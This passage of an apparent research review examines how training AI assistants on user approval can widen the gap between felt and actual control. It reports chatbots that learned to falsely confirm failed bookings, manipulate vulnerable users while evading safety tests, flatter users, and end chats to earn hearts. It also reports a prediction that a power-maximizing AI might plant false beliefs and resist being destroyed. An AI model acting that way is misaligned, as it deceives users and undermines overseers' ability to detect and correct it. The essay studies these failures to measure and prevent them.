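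The users who asked Claude to treat them as a servant would are the study's closest match to the manufactured-control explanation. A servant's manner doesn't change what an assistant can do, so it could easily make users feel more in control without giving them more control over the work. But these users asked for this treatment, and they did get to decide how Claude addressed them. It is unknown whether they then overestimated how well Claude would carry out their other instructions. The study also doesn't report their ratings separately, so it can't show that they were more satisfied than other users.

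Users can direct an AI system and still depend on it. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) reports interviews about romantic relationships with AI, in which users generally said that they directed the relationship because they controlled the prompts and settings. Yet one woman recalled her AI partner telling her that it had held the real autonomy all along, "because you cannot truly leave me". She could change almost anything about her partner, but she may not have been able to stop returning to it. Someone like her might rate her control over the conversation as high and her control over her own habits as low.

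### How to tell the explanations apart

Anthropic could use data it already has to compare approval rates for two kinds of conversations on the same topics and in the same months: those in which users brought a belief or plan and Claude agreed, and those in which users asked Claude to decide. If only the second group scored above average, the manufactured-control explanation would be in doubt. The company could also check how the users with an AI servant rated their conversations. Neither comparison would show how users felt, so Anthropic would also need to ask a random sample of them, before they rate a conversation, who made the decision and whether they were relieved not to have to make it.

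An experiment could then establish what causes the approval. Researchers could recruit people facing a real decision, some with a plan in mind and some who want to be told what to do. Everyone would receive advice that was right for their situation, with the wording chosen at random: an order, a recommendation that leaves the decision to them, or a version that presents the advice as their own idea. If people are satisfied because they have given up control, those who want to be told what to do should rate the order highest while reporting little control. If people are satisfied because they feel in charge, they should prefer the version that credits them with the idea. Both explanations could be true, each for a different group, if people who want direction prefer the order and people with a plan prefer the credit.

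For the servant group, researchers could give two sets of users the same assistant, with a deferential manner for one set and a plain manner for the other, and ask them to predict how many of their next 20 instructions it would carry out correctly. If both versions carried out 15 correctly, but users of the deferential version predicted 19 and the others predicted 16, the deferential manner would have led users to overestimate their control by three more instructions. If the predictions were the same and users still preferred the deferential version, they would simply be enjoying the deference.

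## Does training on approval and engagement widen the gap?

Even if people approve of a behaviour, training an AI system on their approval may not produce more of it. Companies combine approval with other rewards, such as accuracy, that may discourage the behaviour, and a preference model may not learn exactly what users like. For example, Claude's users gave above-average ratings to potentially disempowering interactions, but selecting answers with one of Anthropic's preference models hardly changed the share of disempowering answers. Training can also produce behaviour that users would reject if they could see it, such as falsely reporting that a task is finished. To measure the effect of training, researchers have to compare a system before and after training, or versions that differ only in what the training rewarded. Most such studies measure sycophancy or deception, so they are indirect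 evidence about the control gap.

### When training amplifies agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses training on a preference model mathematically. In its idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here r is the preference model's score for the answer and β is how hard the training optimizes for that score. Suppose a user states a false belief, 20% of the original system's answers agree with it, and every agreeing answer scores one point higher than every correction. Training then raises the agreement rate to about 40% if β is 1 and 65% if β is 2. If agreeing answers instead score one point lower, the rate falls to about 8% when β is 1. So the same training can increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on which answers the preference model scores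 higher.

One study tested how often preference models score agreement above correction. It took factual questions and added either a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that sided with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, and publicly available preference models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, picking the best-scoring answer from a larger set produced more agreement, and on the others it produced less. Stronger optimization would therefore reduce agreement on most of these questions, but a large minority of mistaken users would hear more of it.

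Shapira and his co-authors also conjecture that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own messages, because they may share the misconception in the question. A thumbs-up in a chatbot is usually a rating of this kind. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant evidence from three collections of human judgements. In each, the preferred answer was slightly more often the one that agreed more with the user, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and this preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right.

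For invalid claims about morality or relationships, voters in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two answers, preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Crowdworkers in the second collection preferred it by 3.4 points. In the third, which sampled annotators from five countries to capture diverse values, people slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. This fits the conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's voters usually wrote the questions themselves, but the collections also differ in their topics and instructions.

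### Simulated users who reward the wrong things

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of how badly such training can go. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful answers. In four settings, other language models played the users and rated its replies. Over several rounds, the researchers trained the model to give more of the kinds of reply that earned good ratings and fewer of the kinds that earned bad ones.

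| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage the wish |
| Booking | Not hearing about an error they couldn't see | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A harmful choice that felt good at first | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement with their views | Agree with even extreme views |

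The booking setting comes closest to a control gap. The user asks for a ticket, the booking tool fails, and the chatbot says the ticket is booked. An honest chatbot couldn't have booked it either, but the user would have known and could have tried another website. Because of the lie, the user thinks the request worked and has no reason to try anything else. When the chatbot instead asks whether they really want to travel in such bad weather, a user who cancels may think they simply changed their mind.

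In the therapy setting, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the chatbot learned to give it to those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart by clues in each user's background information, such as that the person was gullible or depended on the chatbot. This makes sense if training maximizes the average reward. Suppose encouragement gains one point with a susceptible user and loses one point with anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lose 0.96 points per user on average, while encouraging only the susceptible 2% would gain 0.02. A company that looked only at average ratings would see a slight improvement.

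Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding examples from safety training, up to 75% of the data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting but made the chatbot look safer on standard tests. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and learned to discourage users from booking, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change after training on user feedback, and showed none for the chatbot that targeted 2% of users.

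The researchers designed the feedback to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what training can do with such feedback but doesn't measure how many real users give it. They describe the advice setting as unrealistic because harmful choices in it always lead to good experiences. They found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but those are also old and small by current standards. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns, which is closer to the patient adviser in Oberman's model, but the training was unstable and did not make the chatbot significantly more harmful.

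Later work suggests that a system can adjust to particular users without training on their feedback. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models questions designed to tempt them into agreeing when they shouldn't. Adding a short user profile before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Conversations with a different person also raised it, so tailoring to the individual doesn't fully explain the increase. Memory features may therefore increase sycophancy even if a company never trains on ratings.

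### A chatbot trained on heart reactions

Meta has tested training on approval with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a preference model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's replies would receive a heart emoji. They trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to this prediction alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to the versions.

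| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

This is good evidence that training on approval produces more approval, although hearts are rare. The 28% increase is from about 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to about 128. The helpfulness score came from another preference model, trained on the judgements of paid annotators, so it doesn't directly measure how much users got done. But if the score is roughly right, the most popular version was also the least useful.

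The goodbyes are a clear example of the causal form of the Goodhart effect. People often give a heart when they end a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" had been about twice as likely as others to receive one. Training on hearts made the chatbot say goodbye more often, and the version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes repeated it when the user was trying to continue. Those users have less control over the conversation and can easily tell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies, which could make users feel less pressured or leave the chatbot with less information about what they want.

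The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Warmth may reduce accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimated that training for warmth increased wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. By making a system warmer, a developer who rewards hearts might unintentionally train it to give in to mistaken users.

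### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar change to ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

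OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

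OpenAI's checks before launch show how a company can miss such a problem. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. People seemed to like the new version in a small A/B test that tracked ratings, choices between answers and usage. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody specifically flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, already discouraged it. The company released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

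OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to stop a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to the impressions of people who try the model. These changes address the failure directly, because they would let OpenAI act on other evidence even when users approve of a model. Its earlier promise to give long-term satisfaction much more weight is harder to assess. It should help against flattery that people tire of, but in Oberman's model, an adviser that cares more about future approval has more reason to encourage people to rely on it.

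### Sycophancy that starts earlier in training

Models can become sycophantic before anyone trains them on preferences, so user ratings aren't the only possible cause, though the GPT-4o episode might suggest they are. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The main stages were predicting ordinary text, supervised fine-tuning (in which a model learns to imitate example answers) and training on preferences. The paper used three tests of sycophancy on each family, for nine comparisons in total.

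Before any preference training, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after it. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the other five the score stayed the same or fell, so the average change across all nine was only about 0.3 points. One of the largest increases came after preference training, in a final stage that rewarded OLMo 3 for answers a computer could check, which has nothing to do with approval. The model's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during that stage.

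These results count against the idea that training on preferences always makes models much more sycophantic. They are weaker evidence about what happens when a company trains on ratings from its own users, because the developers of these open models used fixed collections of preferences. Approval could also influence a model indirectly, through the examples it imitates. OpenAI says its fine-tuning examples come from people or existing models. If earlier models learned to flatter because people approved, a new model that imitates them could pick up the habit before it is trained on any ratings.

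Different kinds of sycophancy may also have different origins. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Even models trained only to predict text shifted towards an answer when someone in the prompt claimed it was right, and they shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable source. But those models largely kept their answer when a user objected afterwards. Every version with further training gave up correct answers more often than the model it started from. Users can change such a chatbot's answer by objecting, which may feel like control, but those who want the right answer are worse off. The tests don't show whether preference training in particular caused the change.

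### What people engage with and what they want

People don't always want more of what they engage with. The best evidence comes from social media. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined Twitter's ranking algorithm, which selected posts by predicting whether users would, for example, reply, repost or linger. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts that user followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, with the two feeds mixed together.

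The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). When asked whether they wanted to see posts like these, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political posts, they preferred the latest posts from accounts they followed, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the site. So engagement was a fair guide to what people wanted in general but a poor guide to which political posts they wanted to see.

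The distinction matters for actual control. If someone lingers over an angry post and the algorithm shows them more of the same, their behaviour has changed the feed, so they have some empowerment in bits, but the feed has not changed in the direction they want. The audit didn't test this directly, because the researchers didn't change what individual users did or ask how much control they felt. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall.

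When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's feed by their stated preferences, anger and hostility fell. Most of the reduction came from removing posts by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. A person could reasonably want a feed with fewer posts from political opponents and still learn less from it.

Platforms may be able to reduce some of these harms without making people enjoy them less. Northwestern University (2026) describes a more recent experiment that compared engagement ranking and a chronological feed with an algorithm that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly. Diversifying feeds this way reduced exposure to toxic content while preserving enjoyment. But a company that earns money from time spent might still prefer engagement ranking, because enjoyment is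 not the same as engagement.

Approval and engagement can also conflict. Meta chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Yet training on hearts produced a chatbot that ended conversations too soon, and Han and colleagues warn that this kind of reward hacking may increase short-term approval but reduce long-term engagement. A company that tracked both would probably notice this problem, but it might miss a habit that raised both ratings and return visits while leaving users less able to get what they want.

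### How companies use these signals now

According to its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI still trains on user feedback but combines it with rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and compliance with the Model Spec. It says its goal isn't to hold users' attention, though it tracks whether they return. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a less favourable New York Times investigation, which found that OpenAI had optimized ChatGPT to increase interaction. The investigation also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Those cases can't establish how often it caused a crisis or which part of its training was responsible.

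Companies have also shown that they can train against sycophancy. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian trade-press article, reports OpenAI's figures for GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o. Sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in targeted tests, and by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users in early measurements of real use. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so these figures do not describe its current models. Anthropic halved Claude's sycophancy about relationships. According to the passage Willison quotes, it judged Claude by whether it pushed back, kept to its position when challenged, praised in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. These criteria should catch flattery and caving in, but probably not a one-sided choice of facts.

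The technology newsletter Platformer reported that making ChatGPT less sycophantic reduced engagement, and that OpenAI spent much of the second half of 2025 looking for ways to increase it again without bringing the old problems back. If so, the company accepted a commercial loss to make its product more honest, which counts against the view that optimizing for engagement always takes priority. The drop also suggests that some users had been coming back partly for the flattery, so the incentive to restore it remains.

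Written rules can also introduce the same bias. Many developers now have an AI judge score answers against a list of desirable qualities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected qualities that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model with rules that emphasized these qualities or played them down. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to playing them down, while qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions. The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately looked for the worst cases, but it shows that replacing users' ratings with written rules doesn't guarantee honest answers.

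OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days, partly in response to user feedback, and this is the best evidence that users can correct a product that goes wrong. But the model's flattery was obvious to anyone who read a few replies. Users would discover the simulated booking assistant's lies only when they tried to travel, and a chatbot that flatters 2% of users might never provoke a public outcry.

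### Felt and actual control in training studies

None of these training studies measured both how much control users felt and how much they had. Williams and colleagues knew whether each booking succeeded, but their users were simulated and had no feelings of control to report. Han and colleagues randomly assigned real users and recorded hearts and return visits, but didn't ask people how much control they felt or check whether they got what they wanted. The studies of open models measured agreement without involving users.

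Training on approval can make a system warmer, more agreeable and, when the feedback can be exploited, dishonest about what it has done. The booking experiment shows how this could widen the control gap, because a user who believes a false confirmation overestimates what their request achieved. But the version of Meta's chatbot that kept saying goodbye received more hearts than the version that didn't, even though it probably made some users feel less in control.

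## How to measure the gap and train for actual control

A survey of satisfaction or autonomy can't on its own reveal a gap between felt and actual control, because it measures only what people feel. Two assistants could both score 70 out of 100 for felt control even if one follows its users' instructions and the other mostly ignores them. A drop in the score after an update is also ambiguous, since users may have lost control or discovered how little they had before. More detailed questions about autonomy don't help, because people still answer them based on how much control they believe they have.

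### Testing whether a changed instruction changes the outcome

Earlier studies did not measure felt and actual control together. Hsu and colleagues measured felt control but not how reliably each slider gave people what they wanted, while Mozilla tested YouTube's buttons but surveyed people's opinions of them separately. In a paired design, researchers would randomly give people a working or an inert version of the same control and record how in control they feel. In a second test, they would measure how often changing an instruction changes the outcome as asked.

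Suppose an assistant that organizes files has a setting for whether it asks before deleting anything. Researchers copy a sample of each user's files and run the same task on the copies with the setting on and then off. The assistant's responsiveness is the share of these tests in which its behaviour changes to match the setting. To measure felt control on the same scale, the researchers ask users how many times out of 100 the assistant would follow the setting if they changed it. The results below are invented.

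| | Working version | Inert version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control (out of 100) | 70 | 62 | −8 |
| Responsiveness | 0.80 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| Control gap (points) | −10 | 57 | +67 |

People with the inert version have almost no control and don't know it, while people with the working version slightly underestimate theirs. Actual control is 75 points lower with the inert version, but felt control is only 8 points lower, so the survey misses 89% of the loss.

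The inert version scores 0.05 instead of zero because AI systems vary between runs, and sometimes the behaviour changes in the right direction by chance. Researchers can measure how often this happens by running tasks twice without changing the setting. If it happens 5% of the time, they should subtract 5 points from the actual control of both versions, and the difference between the two gaps stays at 67 points.

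Testing responsiveness also takes less data than testing feelings, at least for settings like this one. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 150 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference. About 20 pairs of runs per version would be enough to detect the drop in responsiveness.

The same test works for written instructions. Researchers could change "cancel my investment" to "postpone my investment", have the assistant write both letters, and ask someone who hasn't seen the instructions which letter cancels and which postpones. They should draw the instructions from what users ask for and give more weight to the ones users care about. Otherwise an assistant that always got the font right and ignored cancellations could score well. Advice about careers or health is harder to test, because researchers can't observe how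 the same user's life would have gone if they had asked a different question.

Giving people a control that does nothing deceives them. Researchers should therefore ask participants in advance to accept that some settings may not work, avoid testing settings that protect anything important, and explain afterwards which version each person had.

### Following the gap over time

Repeating the test would show whether the gap is growing. Suppose that over a year felt control in the working version rises from 70 to 74 while responsiveness falls from 0.80 to 0.72. Users report more control, but the gap has gone from −10 to +2. The users and their tasks may also have changed, which is one reason the rise in disempowerment potential among Claude's rated conversations in 2025 is hard to interpret. To isolate the effect of an update, a company could keep the old model running, randomly assign new users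 to the old or new model in the same month, and use the same test tasks for both.

Following the same people for several weeks would show how quickly they learn. If the gap among users of the inert version halved in four weeks, they would be correcting about 16% of their remaining error each week. In the earlier model of the control gap, this rate largely determines whether cosmetic features are worth adding, but all the values tried for it so far are invented.

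Between experiments, a company could monitor its ordinary records. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose comparing how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often an interaction would achieve it by chance. Suppose users have four possible goals and an average interaction achieves one of them, so the chance rate is 25%. If users achieve their own goal 70% of the time, the formula shows that outcomes contain at least 0.64 bits of information about the goal. If they succeed only at the chance rate, it gives zero. If they never succeed, it gives about 0.42 bits, because consistent failure is also informative. The company therefore has to check whether success is above or below chance. It also has to know what each user wanted, which the records may not show.

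### Scoring the assistant instead of the user

Testing an assistant's behaviour without users is much faster. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for six behaviours that they expect to support human agency. They define agency as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action.

| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
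|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Cares more about something odd, such as palindromes, than about money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance but not the answer | 33.5% |
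| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages based on handwritten examples and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, used software to sort them into 500 groups of similar messages, and took the most typical message from each group. Another OpenAI model, o3, graded replies to these messages by deducting points from a maximum of ten. In one test, a student asks for help understanding a statistical result but doesn't want a direct explanation. o3 gave ten points to a reply with guiding questions and a suggested experiment, and zero to one that explained the answer outright.

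Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but the ranking depended heavily on the behaviour. They led on deferring important decisions with 59.5%, ahead of Google (42.5%), Meta (30.3%), OpenAI (26.1%) and xAI (17.8%). They came last on avoiding value manipulation with 25.1%, while Meta came first with 56.2%. Newer models weren't consistently better. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 93.5% on maintaining social boundaries, while the later Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the scores are mainly useful for showing how much a behaviour can change between releases.

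The grading seems reasonably reliable. When 468 people rated a sample of 900 replies, o3's scores agreed with their average rating better than individual raters' scores agreed with the average of the others (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). But agreement about a reply doesn't show how it would affect a user. Sturgeon and colleagues couldn't observe anyone gaining or losing control, because their simulated users sent only one message each.

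Some replies might score well by making users feel more in control without giving them more control. A clarifying question gives the user actual control only if the answer affects what the assistant does next, and a model could learn to ask questions and ignore the answers. A paired test would catch this by giving the assistant two different answers and comparing the results. An assistant that declines to make a decision for the user may leave them in charge but no better informed. The test for value manipulation comes closest to measuring actual control, because the assistant has to act on a preference that most people don't share.

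### Ratings given once the consequences are known

Developers could also change what they train for. The smallest change would be to collect people's ratings later. Someone who has just heard that a television has everything they want will probably be pleased with the advice. After a week of watching it, they will know whether the advice was true. But real delays slow down training, many users never answer follow-up questions, and developers can't ethically let people make bad purchases just to collect better data.

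Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, simulate the consequences instead. In their main experiment, a chatbot advises a customer choosing among three products. The customer has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but can't see the specifications. After the conversation, the customer buys something or walks away, and another AI model simulates what happens next. The customer rates the chatbot only after this simulation. For speed, a language model plays the customer during training. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

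The researchers also calculated how well each customer really did. Buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1 and buying nothing scores 0. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,250 when $1,000 would have been enough scores 0.8.

When customers gave ratings immediately, training steadily raised their satisfaction while their real results fell below zero. In one example, the trained chatbot falsely claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. When customers gave ratings after the simulated consequences, both measures rose, and the chatbot admitted that none of the three televisions was suitable. Liang and colleagues also report that training on these later ratings improved both measures for real people in an online study. This is probably the clearest demonstration that the timing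 of a rating can determine whether training on it helps or harms users.

The method depends on the simulation getting the important consequences right. The chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulation, but it will still learn the simulation's mistakes. Predicting how someone will feel two years after changing careers is harder than checking whether a television has 8K resolution. Hindsight also doesn't protect people whose goals have changed. The aspiring novelist who now writes short posts might sincerely give the assistant the highest rating a year later.

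Most people also see only the outcome of the choice they made. A customer who bought a suitable television may never learn that a cheaper one would have been good enough. Satisfaction matched real results more closely when the researchers gave the customer full information before the rating, but people rarely get that information in real life.

Developers should ask users how a particular piece of advice turned out, rather than how much they like the assistant a month later. By Oberman's argument, the second question could reward the assistant for building reliance.

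### Training assistants to raise human empowerment

An assistant might not need ratings if its training rewarded it for increasing the user's empowerment. Empowerment is the maximum information that a person's actions can carry to future states of the world. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) added a measure of human empowerment to an assistant's ordinary reward. The assistant then tries to keep many outcomes within the person's reach, without guessing which one the person wants.

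In a simulated grid, a person surrounded by four heavy blocks needed an assistant to clear a path. One assistant guessed the person's goal from two candidates. It always succeeded when the true goal was one of them, but only 55% of the time when it wasn't, because it sometimes put a block on the goal. The empowering assistant always succeeded, but the person took 4.8 steps, compared with 2.6 when the guessing assistant had the true goal among its candidates.

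The researchers then tested the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft. An AI copilot could override the player's commands but couldn't see the landing site. Calculating empowerment exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each moment and measured how much the craft's final positions varied. When the copilot's reward included this measure, players landed successfully 33% of the time, compared with 17% without it.

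Players also rated their control over the craft higher, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they asked, the difference could have been due to chance. Players' comments suggest that the copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the side thrusters. They had less control over individual movements but more over where they landed.

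Du and colleagues also found that when the copilot gave empowerment too much weight, it overrode the player and hovered. Hovering keeps the player's options open, whereas landing ends the game. An assistant that only keeps options open may therefore prevent people from acting on any of them.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to language models that suggest code as a programmer types. They reasoned that typing predictable code gives the programmer little influence over the finished program, so the assistant should fill in that code and stop where the programmer has a real choice. To create training examples, they took existing programs and used a language model to estimate how likely each next piece of text was. They kept the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the next three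 pieces have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 60% and the threshold is 80%, the assistant learns to suggest the first two and stop, because their combined probability is about 86% and adding the third lowers it to about 51%.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained model that could suggest up to 20 tokens (pieces of text) at a time, without knowing which was which.

| | Trained to empower | Untrained |
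|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

When asked which assistant they would rather use, 78% of participants chose the one trained to empower them. It had learned without ratings, so a developer may not always have to sacrifice approval to give people more control. But its suggestions were about half as long as the other assistant's, and people may have preferred them for that reason. Length is probably not the whole explanation, because in tests with simulated programmers it led to more correct programs than assistants limited to short suggestions. All the tasks were programming puzzles, and Ellis and colleagues did not measure how much control people felt or had. Predictability is also an imperfect guide to what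 a person wants, since someone who wants an unusual solution may have to keep rejecting the usual one.

A more basic objection is that empowerment ignores which outcomes people care about, as in the earlier example of the robot that offered useless toggles. Even in 50,000 random situations without useless options, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment agreed only partly with how much outcomes reveal about a person's goal. Within sets of 50 situations, the same situation scored best on both measures 57.8% of the time.

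### Rewarding the ability to reach many goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to fix this by defining power in terms of goals. For every goal a person might have, the AI system estimates C, the probability that the person would reach it if they tried, reduced slightly for delay. With the setting they favour, the person's power is

I = log₂ Σ C²

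where the sum is over all the possible goals. Someone who can reliably reach any of four goals has 2 bits of power. Someone who can reliably reach two has 1 bit. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching each of four goals has none, because squaring the probabilities favours reliable options over long shots. Useless toggles add nothing unless their positions are on the list of goals.

They then combine different people's power in a way that strongly protects those who have least. At one setting, no gain to one other person who has 1 bit of power can justify taking away someone's last bit. At a stricter setting, even gains to three such people can't justify it.

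Their analysis predicts that the AI system would offer enough options to be useful but not so many that people choose badly. It would make binding commitments about how it will respond to instructions, because people plan better when they know what to expect. It would also sometimes ask for confirmation. If a person presses the wrong button 10% of the time and there is a small penalty for delay, their formula scores acting immediately at 0.89, asking once at 0.96 and asking twice at 0.958, so the system would ask once.

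However, a system that maximizes people's power might mislead them. Heitzig and Potham expect that it could give people false beliefs about how others will behave if accurate beliefs would make everyone less likely to reach their goals. For example, it might persuade two distrustful neighbours that each will contribute to a shared fence, so that both do. The neighbours would gain actual control, but through false beliefs. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing differences between what people believe about others and what the system expects. They also predict that the system would usually let people pause it but would resist being destroyed, because losing it permanently would leave people with less power.

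To reduce dependence, they suggest having the system plan as though it might someday start acting randomly or even against people's interests. It would then have a reason to preserve skills and alternatives that people could fall back on.

These predictions come from mathematical analysis of simple situations and, in some cases, informal reasoning. An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), also refers to a learning experiment in a small simulated grid. The system would need a good model of how people behave and a sensible list of goals. If the system could influence the list, it might add goals that are easy to meet. Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

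### When helping one person disempowers another

An assistant that helps its user can also reduce other people's control. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the best meeting rooms, leaving colleagues with fewer choices. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small simulated grids where a user and a bystander each tried to reach their own goals, and the assistant could move boxes that blocked their paths. The bystander counted as disempowered if their actions had less influence on future events than they would with an assistant that acted randomly. The table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts for each kind of assistant.

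| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants blocked the bystander's path. Others left a trapped bystander in a corner because freeing them wouldn't help the user. The 96% figure arose because assistants that served the user's goal often froze the bystander to stop them getting in the way. Training for empowerment was no worse for bystanders than inferring the user's goal, and far better when the assistant had the most power. These rates count any loss of influence, however small, so they don't measure how much control bystanders lost.

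Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the combined empowerment of the user and the bystander. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and had no significant effect in the rest. But users reached their goals significantly less often. Somebody has to decide how much each person's control should count, and a company whose customers are the users has little reason to give bystanders equal weight. A paired test could reveal bystanders' loss of control if it also measured how often colleagues' requests succeed with and without the manager's assistant.

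### Limiting influence and memory

Developers could limit an assistant's opportunity to make people dependent instead of changing what it tries to do. Oberman compares a cap on how much of a user's behaviour can follow the assistant's advice with resets that return reliance to a low level after each session.

A cap limits the damage. In his example, a user who follows the advice in at most 20% of rounds still does the task they value in at least 80%. He also proves a general limit on the loss for more complicated situations, but it is informative only for very low caps. If the next round's approval counts for 95% as much as this round's, the cap must be below 5%. Even with a cap, the adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to the limit. The cap would have to be set outside the conversation so that the adviser can't talk the user out of it. For example, a hospital could require doctors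 to record their own diagnosis before seeing the AI system's.

Resets can remove the incentive altogether, as they do with Oberman's numbers in sessions of up to 15 rounds, but reliance can still grow within a session. With the same numbers, an adviser that cultivated reliance anyway could raise it from zero to about 13% in 15 rounds, or from 50% to about 57% if the user started out following half the advice. Neither resets nor caps undo harm that has already happened, such as quitting a job on bad advice or forgetting how to navigate.

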